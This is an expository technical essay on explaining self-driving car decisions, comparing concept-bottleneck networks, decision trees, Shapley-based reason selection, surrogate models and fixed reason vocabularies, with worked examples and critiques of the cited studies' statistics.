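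The same case also shows the limit of the claim that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, but contradicts this a few paragraphs later by describing a car that braked because of a backup system. The design supports a narrower claim, that the concepts determine which candidate the planner prefers. The car's motion also depends on components before and after that choice. If the trajectory generator produces only candidates that slow down, the car slows down whatever their scores are. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case because the trajectory generator turned out to have caused the braking.

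Engineers could fix most of this with ordinary logging. The program can detect when the emergency system overrides the planner, and could then display "emergency braking" instead of a concept. It could also print a reason from the concept layer only when the generator has produced at least one candidate that keeps the current speed.

### Whether people predicted the car better

Kenny and his colleagues wanted to improve what they call people's mental models of the car, which they measured by how well people predicted its behaviour. They tested this online, as well as with the safety driver on the track. According to The Rundown, the final designs included one study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situational awareness with 99 participants left after attention checks. The 2024 version reported a study with 120 participants. The study with 99 people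 compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News describes the improvement as significant, which in statistics means that it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may still be small.

Speed and steering are a fair baseline for a dashboard, but a low one for testing whether it matters that the concepts come from inside the planner. Almost any correct remark about the scene, such as "cyclist ahead on the right", should help a viewer more than the steering angle does. The test would need another group that sees the output of semantic functions computed from the same traffic. If that group did as well as the group shown the planner's concepts, the gain would be due to the information about the road, and the bottleneck would have added nothing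 for these viewers.

People drove the car manually while it recorded the public-road scenes, so the planner did not cause the motion in those recordings. If the participants had to predict that motion, the concepts can only have helped by describing the situation. The study therefore supports using concepts to inform people but provides almost no evidence about the concepts' faithfulness. The cyclist and cone cases are better evidence on this question, though they are single cases on one track.

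The experts and non-experts also had more time than a driver does. According to The Rundown, the project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept for limited scenarios and one type of planner, and adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A safety driver is not watching the road while reading "approaching stopped vehicle: 0.62". No result so far shows fewer crashes.

### What a score can carry besides its name

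A bottleneck guarantees that the decision depends on the scores, but a score can contain more information than its name describes. When the second part of the network uses that extra information, researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead, and the classifier gives this concept a score of 0.99 on a wet road and 0.97 on a dry one. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.99 = 0.01 on the wet road and −ln 0.97 = 0.03 on the dry one, so the concept target hardly penalizes the difference. But if the reward layer has a weight of −100 on this score, the difference of 0.02 becomes 2 points of reward, almost three times the gap between the two options in the earlier table. The wet road would change how the car brakes, but the display would show "approaching stopped vehicle" at 99 or 97 per cent. The explanation "because of a stopped vehicle" would then be partly false, even though the vehicle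 is there and the decision passes through that score.

Training encourages leakage, where concept scores carry information their names do not cover, whenever the vocabulary is too small for the task. The imitation target rewards the use of any helpful information, and that information can reach the decision only through the named scores. CW-Net combines such a vocabulary with an imitation target. The 2024 figures suggest that its concepts are often wrong, yet the wrapped planner drives within 1 per cent of the original. Leakage could explain this, but so could a benchmark too insensitive to reveal the damage, or a trajectory generator and backup rules that largely determine the driving. I would favour leakage over the other two explanations only after someone had tested for it. A simple test would be to collect scenes with identical concept labels and check whether the rewards still vary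 with something unnamed, such as rain.

Several remedies exist, and each has a drawback. The program can round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the decision, so that 0.97 and 0.99 both become 1. Six concepts then allow at most 64 different inputs to the final stage, few enough to read easily but probably too few for driving. Even with rounding, if both parts train together, the network can learn to output 1 for an absent concept when that improves the decision.

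The order of training matters for this reason. If the concept classifier learns from the concept labels alone and engineers then freeze it, training on the decision target can't change its scores, but the final stage can still use any extra information the scores happen to contain. To prevent that as well, engineers can train the final stage on the true concept labels, so that it never sees a fractional score such as 0.97 during training. However, it then won't have learned to handle the classifier's errors on the road. A fourth option is to add a score that is explicitly left unnamed and carries the remaining information. The display can then report how much of a decision came from the named concepts and how much from the unnamed score.

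### Training the concepts to carry the effect

Rountree and colleagues argue that work on concept bottlenecks, in which they include CW-Net, typically lacks a formal causal analysis. Like CW-Net, their CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network) starts from a frozen network and sends everything through named concepts, but it is also trained to give those concepts the right effect on the output. Julie Shah of MIT is an author of both the CW-Net and CCW-Net papers.

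Each concept j gets a vector Mⱼ, a short list of numbers, in place of a single score. The vector's length stands for whether the concept is present, and its direction for how it appears in this situation. Let h(M) be the output for all the vectors together, h(0) the output when all of them are zero, and

dⱼ = h(only Mⱼ) − h(0)

the contribution of concept j on its own. The training then pushes the network towards three conditions:

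- Necessity: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one typical of its presence leaves the output unchanged.
- Sufficiency: h(0) plus the contributions dⱼ of the concepts that are present equals the expert's output.
- Independence: h(M) − h(0) equals the sum of all the dⱼ.

A separate model learns what each concept's vector looks like when the concept is present, and it supplies the replacement vectors for the first condition. This condition requires that absent concepts have no influence. "Necessity" is an unusual name for it, because a necessary condition is normally one without which the outcome would not occur.

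One test used a simulated aircraft that follows another through its manoeuvres. The four concepts were lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and exactly two are present at any time. In CCW-Net, 94.5 per cent of the effect on the output came through the concepts that were present, compared with 50.0 per cent in prior work. A network that relied equally on all four concepts, whether or not they were present, would be expected to score 50 per cent. By this measure, displaying the present concepts in the earlier kind of network would have been no better than displaying the absent ones.

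The driving test is much less informative about driving in traffic. It uses a video-game-like environment in which a car follows an empty track. Its three concepts are left, right and straight, which explain little because they nearly repeat the steering decision.

Independence is also a questionable aim on a motorway, because a cut-in into a short gap is more dangerous than the sum of the two hazards. Suppose a good driver would give a braking command of 0.2 for a cut-in alone, 0.1 for a short gap alone, and 0.8 for both together. The separate contributions add up to 0.3, so a network that brakes this way violates the condition by 0.5, and training will push it towards adding the two effects. The network could satisfy the condition and still brake correctly if the direction of the cut-in vector also encoded the length of the gap. That would be leakage again, which the three conditions don't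 forbid for a concept that is present.

An optional fourth term raises a different problem. It requires every concept that is present to account for at least an equal share of the total effect, so if two are present, each must account for at least half. "Left lane faster" is true in about half of all motorway samples, mostly without any lane change, so this term would train the network to react to a condition that perhaps should not affect its output. The explanation would become faithful because the engineers had changed the classifier to match it. This may be acceptable in an aircraft whose pilots already think in these four concepts. In traffic, it requires confidence that the concepts include the right reasons, and Rountree and colleagues assume that theirs capture the key factors behind the output.

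### Decision trees as the classifier

With a decision tree there is no need to train for agreement between reason and decision. A small invented one for motorway traffic could consist of these tests:

1. Is the left lane at least 1 metre per second faster than the preceding vehicle? If not, keep the lane.
2. Is the preceding vehicle less than 40 metres ahead? If not, keep the lane.
3. Is there a free space of at least 30 metres in the left lane? If not, keep the lane. If so, change left.

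The first test is almost the same as the General Motors function but adds a margin. Here the test is part of the classifier, and no lane change happens unless it is true. The tests also prevent leakage, because each one returns only yes or no and does not change during use.

The full path through a decision tree can include answers that are not reasons for its prediction. Suppose a car has a faster lane to its left and a slow vehicle 20 metres ahead, but no free space beside it. The answers along the path are yes, yes, no, and the tree predicts that the car will keep its lane. The first two answers favour a lane change, so the reason for the prediction is the third. A program can identify it by flipping each answer in turn and checking whether the prediction changes.

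Gallitz, Botsch and Utschick, in *Validation by Design*, tested trees of this kind on the highD recordings of German motorways. Their predictor first estimates how many seconds remain until a lane change, then passes the case to one of several small trees, each specialized for a different time range. The trees for early prediction mainly use the arrangement of the vehicles, while those for late prediction mainly use acceleration. In one example, the vehicle ahead is slow and the left lane is fast, and the predictor forecasts a change to the left once a car in that lane has passed. A full explanation must also include which tree was used, since another tree might have given a different answer for the same traffic.

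| Model | False alarms | Mean time of reliable prediction before the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 62 | 3.89 s |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 95 | 3.91 s |
| LSTM | 103 | 3.84 s |
| Small decision trees | 0 | 3.44 s |

The trees raised no false alarms, but they recognized lane changes 0.40 to 0.47 seconds later, which is 12 to 14 metres of road at 30 metres per second. These results are linked, because Gallitz and colleagues accept a prediction only after several identical decisions in a row, and a longer wait reduces false alarms in any model but delays its warnings. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the trees' advantage would remain if all four models warned equally early. The test set was also small and artificially balanced, with 209 samples each of left changes, right changes and no change. On a real motorway, the vast majority of moments contain no lane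 change, and any of them can produce a false alarm. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that readable models must be far worse than networks, at least for lane changes on a straight motorway with good measurements.

An engineer can also prove that a tree has a desired property for every possible input, which test driving cannot do. For example, the invented tree never predicts a left lane change without free space on the left, because only one of its four endings is "change left" and reaching it requires a yes to the third test. Larger trees can be checked by a program. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues did this for their decision-tree predictor GRIT by translating the trees and the desired property into logical formulas and having a solver search for a counterexample. The solver either proves that no counterexample exists or gives the engineer a concrete traffic situation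 in which the property fails.

Such a proof covers the tree but not the measurements it receives. If the tracking software puts a lorry in the wrong lane, the tree may receive a measurement of 30 metres of free space where the lorry actually is, and the proven property still holds for that measurement. In a car that works from camera images, a neural network has to supply "free space on the left" before a tree can test it, and that output can be wrong in the same ways as CW-Net's "stopped vehicle" concept.

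## Choosing among several true conditions

Suppose a car moves over from the right lane and takes the place directly ahead of the ego vehicle. It drives at 9 metres per second, while the previous preceding vehicle drove at 13. The cars in the left lane average 12 metres per second and those in the right lane 11. The six motorway functions, in their usual order, now return

(0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1),

so a car has cut in from the right and both neighbouring lanes are faster. A single event switched on all three conditions. The lane-speed functions use the preceding vehicle's speed for comparison, and against the old one at 13 metres per second, both returned 0.

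The classifier predicts braking. The display can name one, two or all three of the true conditions, which gives seven combinations. It can also add "and not" with one, two, all or none of the three false conditions, which gives eight. That makes 7 × 8 = 56 possible sentences, and Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe give no rule for choosing among them. Their own example, "brake because cut in from right and not lane slowdown", is one of the 56. Another is "brake because left lane is faster", which names a true condition but makes no sense as a reason for braking.

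### What "not" rules out

The words "not lane slowdown" come from the 0 in fourth place, which means only that the slowdown condition is false. A passenger will probably take them to mean that a closing gap played no part in the prediction. Suppose the gap to the new car has shrunk by 14 per cent since it moved in. The function returns 0 because the condition is true only when the gap shrinks by more than 15 per cent. But the classifier receives the positions themselves, so the shrinking gap may still have raised the probability of braking considerably.

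A condition can even affect a prediction because it is false. For example, the classifier might predict braking instead of a lane change because the left lane is slow. The display could then print "and not because the left lane is faster", even though the slow left lane is part of the reason for the prediction.

In the opening scene, "right lane faster" is true but may have had no effect on the prediction. A passenger might want to know that, but the system cannot print it because it uses "not" only for conditions that evaluate to zero. In everyday English, "not" can also reject a true condition as the reason, so someone who left a party "not because he was tired" may well have been tired.

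A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the prediction, for example "the car would have kept its speed if nobody had cut in". To answer a contrastive question such as "why brake and not change lane?", a program has to find a change that would have switched the prediction from braking to changing lane.

### Selecting a reason from a decision tree

In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) studied how a good driver selects reasons by recording a driving instructor thinking aloud in London traffic. In three hours of video with 87 stops and 60 lane changes, he usually announced an observation and then his plan. When there was a lot to see, he mentioned only the most relevant things. He also made counterfactual remarks, for example about where he would have ended up if he had tried to go around a bus.

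The researchers then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict whether the vehicle would stop, move on, or change lane to the left or right. They used 2,755 video frames. Each gave the forest five inputs: what was happening in the vehicle's own lane, in the adjacent oncoming lane and in the adjacent lane going the same way, the state of the traffic light, and the vehicle's plan. The program explains a prediction as follows:

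1. Compute how important each input was for this prediction.
2. Take the trees that voted for the predicted action, and choose the one whose path contains the inputs that recur most often.
3. Follow that tree's path and merge repeated tests of one input, so that "below 50" and "below 10" become "below 10".
4. Keep the condition with the highest importance, and any others with more than half that importance.
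5. Turn the remaining conditions into a sentence.

The importance measure is the Shapley value, here

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ_S [M(S ∪ {i}) − M(S)] / C(N−1, |S|),

where N is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs without i, M(S) is the model's output when it uses only the inputs in S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With five inputs, the formula averages the effect of adding input i to 16 different sets.

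Suppose the values in the motorway scene were 0.30 for the cut-in and 0.14 for each of the two lane-speed conditions. The limit would be 0.15, so the program would name only the cut-in. But both lane-speed conditions are true because the preceding vehicle is slow. If the vocabulary had a single condition for the slow vehicle, its value might be about 0.28, and the program would name it too. The selection therefore depends partly on how the engineers divided the vocabulary into conditions.

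For a counterfactual explanation, the program looks for the nearest leaf of the tree with a different action, or with the action the user asked about. It goes back to the last test that the two paths share, reverses the answer there and lists the conditions that lead to the new leaf. An engineer can forbid changes to certain inputs, and the program then looks further up the tree for another leaf. Without such a constraint, the program could give an unhelpful explanation such as "the vehicle would move if it planned to move".

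In one scene, the vehicle stopped behind a stationary vehicle at a red light. The program selected only the light for its explanation: "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". The counterfactual, which Omeiza and colleagues did not allow to change the plan, included two conditions for driving on, a green light and a free lane. A green light alone would not have been enough on this path through the tree. Most people would give the shorter explanation, but a passenger could wrongly infer from it that the car will move as soon as the light changes.

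The forest predicted the action correctly in 75 per cent of test frames. Twenty people with UK driving licences then rated explanations for twelve short videos, three for each action. For stops, an average of 14 of the 20 rated the factual explanation as fully correct, and an average of 13 gave the counterfactual one that rating. For right lane changes, an average of only 2.3 gave the factual explanation the top rating.

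The program also reports how mixed the training frames were at the chosen leaf of the tree, as a measure of uncertainty. This measure did not reliably identify bad reasons. In one case, the program explained a left lane change by the vehicle's plan to move to the right lane next, but reported zero uncertainty. When Omeiza and colleagues compared the wording with reference explanations, the more certain explanations were closer to the reference for stops and right lane changes, but the less certain ones were closer for the other two actions.

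Two design choices made selection easier than it would be on the road. If a lane contained several road users, the annotators entered only the one that most influenced the driver, so they had already made part of the selection. The "plan" was the vehicle's action a few frames later, which a program can look up in a recording but a car would have to get from its planner.

### Imitating the system

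The London forest makes the predictions itself, so the paths that explain a prediction are the ones that produced it. If the predictor is a neural network or a company's closed software, an engineer can train a surrogate, a usually simpler model that imitates the predictor's output. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the control software of two unmanned boats on the Charles River in Boston.

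The surrogate receives five facts about the boat's state: whether a plan is ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective has changed, and whether there is an obstacle. It uses them to predict one of six behaviours: wait, transit, survey, hold position, transit on a changed route, or avoid an obstacle. The researchers trained several models on 5,056 samples from ten simulated missions. A decision tree reproduced the software's behaviour in 89.8 per cent of cases and a neural network in 89.9 per cent, so they chose the tree because people can read it.

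The tree was right on 99 per cent of 1,331 samples from a real trial. The trial was probably easier than the simulations, because it did not include holding position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors come from an internal state of the software that is missing from the five inputs.

The inputs were ranked by Shapley value to find the reason for each behaviour. In one scene, the tree's path tested three inputs, and the current objective had the largest Shapley value. In another, the boat had already started its survey, but the surrogate predicted the wrong behaviour and the program gave a false explanation.

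Even a surrogate that always predicts the right behaviour can give the wrong reason. Suppose the motorway classifier predicts braking whenever the gap is under 15 metres, and nearly all such gaps in the recordings follow a cut-in. A surrogate that receives only the six semantic categories would learn to predict braking after a cut-in. It would almost always agree with the classifier, but it would give the cut-in as the reason, even though the classifier would also predict braking if the gap had been short for a minute. The accuracies that Gavriilidis and colleagues report measure how well the surrogate predicts behaviour, not how often its reasons match the software's.

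Still, a surrogate of this kind would improve on the General Motors system in one respect, because it is trained to predict the classifier's output, which the semantic branch never uses. It would at least learn that a faster left lane goes with lane changes rather than braking, and so avoid the least sensible of the 56 sentences.

### Simulating what else could have happened

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) select reasons by replaying the traffic many times. In their opening example, another vehicle cuts in ahead of a self-driving car and begins to slow down, and the car changes lane. When asked why the car changed lane, their program, CEMA, first gives the purpose, to reach the destination sooner. When asked why changing lane was faster, it answers, "Because the other vehicle is slower than us and is decelerating".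 This answer leaves out the cut-in, although that is also true.

CEMA goes back to a moment before the action and simulates many continuations, using a model of how all the vehicles might behave. For each continuation, it records what the other vehicles did and whether the car took the action. It then fits a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, that predicts the action from these features, and ranks the features by their weight. To explain the action's purpose, it compares the car's average rewards, such as a shorter travel time, with and without the action. The ranking is based on a psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what really happened and pick the causes that correlate most strongly with the outcome.

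An invented set of 100 simulations for the motorway scene shows why the features have to go into the classifier together.

| Simulated traffic | Simulations | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in from the right, right lane faster | 50 | 45 |
| No cut-in, right lane faster | 10 | 1 |
| No cut-in, right lane not faster | 40 | 4 |

On its own, "right lane faster" looks like a strong cause of braking only because every cut-in also makes the right lane faster than the new preceding vehicle. Braking occurs in 46 of the 60 simulations where the condition is true and 4 of the 40 where it is false, but without a cut-in it occurs in 10 per cent of simulations whether or not the right lane is faster. A classifier that receives both features can attribute the difference in braking to the cut-in.

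The earlier test changed the traffic in one scene and reran the classifier. This approach does the same across a whole range of likely scenes, and a good traffic model also avoids impossible ones. To explain the motorway classifier this way, an engineer would have to run it on every simulated scene and record its prediction. If another driver model decided when the ego vehicle brakes, the result would explain that model instead of the classifier.

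The starting point of the simulations can change the explanation. If they start half a second after the cut-in, they all contain it. A feature that never varies can't correlate with anything, so CEMA's explanation would have to be something else, such as the new car's low speed. Gyevnar and colleagues allow either a fixed interval or the start of a distinct change in the car's behaviour. Both are reasonable, but they could lead to different reasons for the same braking.

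Gyevnar and colleagues report that the causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in simulated driving scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. In a user study, participants rated CEMA's explanations on average at least as highly as ones written by people. A passenger can also ask CEMA about an action the car did not take, such as why it braked instead of changing lane.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

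All these methods assume that an engineer has chosen one model to explain. Breiman pointed out in 2001 that one prediction task often has many models with similar error rates. He named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's 1950 film (*Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025), which tells of a crime from four conflicting perspectives. *Can we Agree?* (2023) stresses that such models may base their predictions on different features.

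In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for predictions of driving actions. Their models receive qualitative scene graphs, which Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*. Each road user or object is a node, and a line connects any two that appear in the same frame. The line is labelled with words instead of exact measurements, for example that a pedestrian is far from the car, to its northwest and getting closer. The program derives these words from coordinates, much as a semantic function does. It repeats this for every frame, so the line also records how the relation changes.

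To explain why a car stopped, Belmecheri and colleagues' program pairs the car with each other object and scores how typical the pair's recent relations are of a stop. In their example, one pair scores 0.8 and another 0.2, so the program gives the object in the higher-scoring pair as the reason. They call such explanations "post-hoc rationalizations" because the program observes the car from outside.

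Selecting objects this way is difficult because every pair in a training scene is labeled with the car's action, including pairs with parked cars that did not influence that action. A random forest that classified pairs into five actions found only 39.3 per cent of those labeled "stop", and only 27.1 per cent of its "stop" predictions were correct. Separate classifiers for each action all had a precision of 100 per cent, but such a uniform result suggests that Belmecheri and colleagues tested each classifier only on examples of its own action, where false positives were impossible.

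Spieker and colleagues used 2,131 scenes from nuScenes, with labels for the objects relevant to the driver's decision. The models had to predict one of twelve actions, each a combination of steering and speed. The researchers kept every model f whose loss on the validation data satisfied

L(f) < L(f_ref) + ε,

where f_ref is a reference model. They set ε to 0.05, which they interpret as reaching at least 95 per cent of the best model's performance. All 100 of their boosted tree models qualified. These models consist of many small decision trees added together, and they judge one pair of objects at a time. Of 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene at once, 32 qualified. The models in each group differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers used Shapley values to rank each model's 42 or 45 input features by importance, and then compared the rankings.

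To compare entire rankings they used Kendall's W, which is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of models and n the number of features. To get S, one adds up the ranks each feature received and sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two models rank three features 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, the totals are 4, 5 and 9. Their average is 6, so S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and W = 168/216 = 0.78. Identical rankings give 1.

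| Models | Predictions compared | Mean W | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | all | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | correct only | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Graph networks | all | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Graph networks | correct only | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

If m models rank at random, W averages 1/m, or 0.03 for 32 models. The graph networks' W was 0.07, so they agreed hardly more than random rankings would. The boosted trees agreed much better, with an average correlation of about 0.3 between the rankings of any two models.

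Spieker and colleagues take the value of 1.00 to mean that the graph networks sometimes agree perfectly. More likely, only one network was correct in those scenes, because a single ranking always scores 1.00. Small groups could also explain why the mean doubles for correct predictions, since random rankings by eight models already average 0.13 and smaller groups average more.

They also checked whether the models had the same features among their k most important ones, using Fleiss' kappa:

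κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. For the most influential features they found values of 0.6 to 0.9, which they call reassuring. But the version of kappa they cite treats "important" and "not important" as equally likely, so P_e is 0.5. If two models each mark a different one of 42 features as important, they still agree on the other 40, and κ is 0.90. Choosing features at random would give about 0.91 for k = 1, 0.58 for k = 5 and 0.00 for k = 20. If the researchers used this version, their values for the top features are no evidence of agreement.

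The low values of W may exaggerate the disagreement from a passenger's point of view, because W depends on the order of all the features, including any that hardly matter. A prediction also counts as correct here if the model identified an object that people had labeled as relevant. Two models can therefore both support "because of the pedestrian" and differ only on whether the pedestrian's distance or direction of movement mattered more.

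Disagreement between models doesn't show that any one model's explanation is wrong. If one model predicts braking when the gap is under 15 metres and another when the time headway is under 1.5 seconds, they will usually make the same prediction at 10 metres per second. But "because the gap is short" is faithful to the first model and "because the time headway is short" is faithful to the second. Agreement doesn't show that an explanation is right either, because all the models may have learned the same misleading pattern.

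The disagreement shows that an accurate model's reasons are not the only ones the data support. This is a more serious problem for surrogates. An engineer can test the reasons of the one classifier a car runs, but many surrogates may match that classifier's decisions equally well for different reasons, and their accuracy doesn't show which surrogate's reasons are the classifier's own.

Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is inherent in explaining driving actions. Their data only partly support this. The boosted trees agreed far more than the graph networks did on the same scenes, so the type of model evidently matters too. They also report performance only relative to the best model, so the models may all be mediocre, which could account for some of the disagreement.

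One of their proposals is a consensus explanation, made up of the features that are important in many good models. This would suit a passenger who wants to know what usually makes drivers brake in such a scene. It would be a poor tool for an engineer looking for a fault, because the fault may exist only in the model installed in the car, and a consensus would leave it out.

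## What a fixed list of reasons leaves out

A program that selects reasons can only choose from the conditions on its list. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind the ego vehicle on a motorway, and the driver brakes to let it past. The preceding vehicle is 70 feet ahead and moving steadily, nobody has cut in, the left lane is slow and the right lane is slightly faster. The six General Motors functions return (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). If the classifier correctly predicts braking, the display gives the faster right lane as the reason. If the right lane is slow too, there is no reason to insert after "because of" in the template.

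The classifier may have had a better reason. Its input covers vehicles up to 90 feet behind, so it includes the ambulance as a fast-approaching track, but not the siren. None of the six functions takes vehicles behind into account.

A hand-written vocabulary has four limits: its coverage is incomplete, its conditions can be too coarse, those conditions reflect what their designers expected to matter, and they depend on measurements that may be wrong.

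### A "none of these" output

The simplest fix for the ambulance scene is to print "none of these" whenever all six functions return 0. But each lane-speed condition is true about half the time, regardless of the ambulance. If the two were independent, at least one would be true about three quarters of the time. Both depend on the preceding vehicle's speed, so they are probably true together more often than independent conditions would be. That lowers the share, but the program would still give a neighbouring lane's speed as the reason in at least about half of such encounters.

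An engineer could instead train "none of these" as a seventh category. Its examples would be ambulances, debris on the road and drivers looking for their exit, which have little in common except that no function covers them. The average of their activations might not resemble the activation for any one of them, and a new case that no function covers might not resemble any training example.

A better program would check whether the listed conditions affect the prediction. It would make all the true conditions false at once in a copy of the input and rerun the classifier. If the probability of braking only falls from 0.70 to 0.68, the conditions explain almost none of it, and the display can read "Braking expected, reason unknown". Testing the conditions one at a time could miss two that are each enough to predict braking, because making one false would leave the other true.

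### Twenty-one reasons for city traffic

A longer list should leave fewer gaps. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* that a finite list of reasons is enough for most decisions in traffic. Drivers ignore most of what they see, such as parked cars and people on the pavement, and respond to a few "action-inducing" objects, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road. Each of these objects supplies a reason, so any one action has few possible reasons. For unusual cases, such as a broken tree limb in the road, Xu and colleagues suggest extending the list step by step. They set aside actions that no object prompts, such as slowing down on an empty desert road to save energy.

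Their dataset, BDD-OIA, has four actions and 21 explanations:

| Action | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Move forward | green light; following traffic; clear road |
| Stop or slow down | traffic light; traffic sign; obstacle (car, person, rider or other) |
| Turn or change lane to the left | no lane, obstacles or a solid line on the left; car is in the left-turn lane; light allows the turn; car in front is turning left |
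| Turn or change lane to the right | the same six for the right |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 22,924 five-second street clips, each showing at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. The workers marked every possible action, not only the one the driver took, so some explanations are reasons against an action, such as a solid line on the left.

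Xu and colleagues don't report how often the workers agreed. Two of their published counts also look odd. They give 5,255 labels for a rider as the obstacle but only 233 for a car, though the images show about twelve vehicles on average. Some of the counts may be listed under the wrong names.

The list has no entry for emergency vehicles. An ambulance ahead would have to count as a car or as "other", and one behind would not appear in the image. Extending the list step by step works only if somebody notices a missing entry, which is harder when every stop already has a label that roughly fits.

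Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict actions and explanations together. It detects objects in the last frame of a clip, keeps the ten that seem most relevant, combines them with a summary of the whole image, and outputs 4 action scores and 21 explanation scores. Training reduces

L = L_A + λ L_E,

where L_A is the error on the actions, L_E the error on the explanations, and λ the weight of the explanations. The results below are F1 scores, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

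| λ | Actions, overall | Left turn or lane change | Explanations, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions only) | 0.675 | 0.419 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.504 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.630 | 0.422 |
| Explanations only | – | – | 0.418 |

The network predicted actions better when it was also trained to predict the explanations. Xu and colleagues think this is because, with the explanation labels, it doesn't have to infer on its own that a car must stop because the light is red. This should help most for actions with few examples, and the gains were indeed larger for the two turning actions than for going forward or stopping.

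The effect is probably real, since the rise was steady over four settings, but its size is uncertain. A later team reran the λ = 1 model with the original code and got an action score of 0.705 instead of 0.734, a difference of half the reported gain. Some explanations also nearly repeat an action label. For example, "no lane on the left" already rules out a lane change to the left. So the network may have benefited simply from more information about its rarer actions.

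The improvement doesn't make the explanations faithful either, since an engineer could delete the 21 explanation outputs after training without changing a single action.

The longer list also reduces accuracy. The overall F1 for explanations is 0.422, but the average over the 21 categories is only 0.208, because the network recognizes the rare ones badly. Some categories have only about 150 labels in the whole dataset, and each new category for an unusual event is likely to have similarly few.

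### Obstacles without distances

Suppose a lorry in the right lane is level with the car in one scene and 60 metres ahead in another. Both scenes get the label "obstacles on the right lane", but the car can move over only in the second. If all their other labels match, no rule that uses only the labels can be right about both scenes.

*InAction* (Jing, Xia and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to BDD-OIA, using the same label as its example. Jing, Xia and colleagues also doubt that any finite list written by people can cover all driving scenes. They note that Xu and colleagues' network once output both a green light and a car as an obstacle as reasons, then predicted "move forward" without indicating how the two reasons led to that prediction.

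The direct remedy is to split the categories by distance, but this would leave fewer examples of each, and the network already has too few of the rare categories. BDD-OIA has six kinds of obstacle label, so dividing each into near, middle and far would lengthen the list from 21 entries to 33. The 163 labels for a person in the way would be split into an average of about 54 for each distance.

Jing and colleagues kept the 21 labels and added patterns that the network learns for itself, called prototypes. The procedure works as follows:

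1. The network divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. During training it learns 24 prototypes, six for each action, which are lists of numbers of the same kind.
3. It scores how closely each patch matches each prototype.
4. A final layer combines these scores with the network's scores for the 21 written explanations to predict the action.

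The match score is

s = log( (d + 1) / (d + ε) ),

where d is the distance between the patch and the prototype and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a distance of 9 scores 0.11. Only close matches therefore count for much.

The final layer has a separate weight for each prototype in each patch, so an object's position can affect the decision. For example, one prototype responds to red traffic lights. It counts against going forward when it responds in the upper part of the image, but against turning left only when it responds in the top left corner. Position also roughly indicates distance, because nearer objects on the road usually appear lower in the image.

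| Model | Actions, overall F1 | Explanations, overall F1 | Explanations, average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, as published | 0.734 | 0.422 | 0.208 |
| Same model, rerun by Jing and colleagues | 0.705 | 0.501 | 0.293 |
| InAction | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.347 |

InAction clearly improves explanations, but it predicts actions only slightly better than the rerun, and its action score is below the one Xu and colleagues published. On a second dataset with three speed decisions, InAction reached 71.9 per cent accuracy with single frames, against 64.3 per cent for the older model. It reached 73.4 per cent with whole video sequences, which the older model did not receive.

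The F1 scores may slightly underrate InAction. In one test image, a vehicle in the left lane is quite close, but the annotators did not mark it and listed a left turn as possible. InAction predicted only "move forward", which counts as an error, although Jing and colleagues think the model was right.

The prototypes add little for a passenger. They have no names, so a person has to look at the image patches that best match a prototype and decide what it seems to represent, such as red lights. A display would still take its words from the 21 labels, which give no distances. The prototypes also determine only part of the decision, because InAction adds their result to a second prediction made directly from the image features.

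### Sorting the reasons people give

One way to check a list's coverage is to collect explanations that people wrote freely and see whether they fit. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16,392 explanations of dashcam videos, the same collection that Kim and colleagues used to train their explanation system. The team drew up a list of 32 driving contexts from the research literature, then revised it after a transport researcher checked it against dashcam recordings. The list includes a context for emergency vehicles, which covers the ambulance.

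Three OpenAI language models assigned each explanation to one category. If the first two chose the same category, that category was used; otherwise, the third model's choice was used. There was no "other" category, so every explanation had to go into one of the 32 on the list. The study therefore can't show how many explanations those categories really cover.

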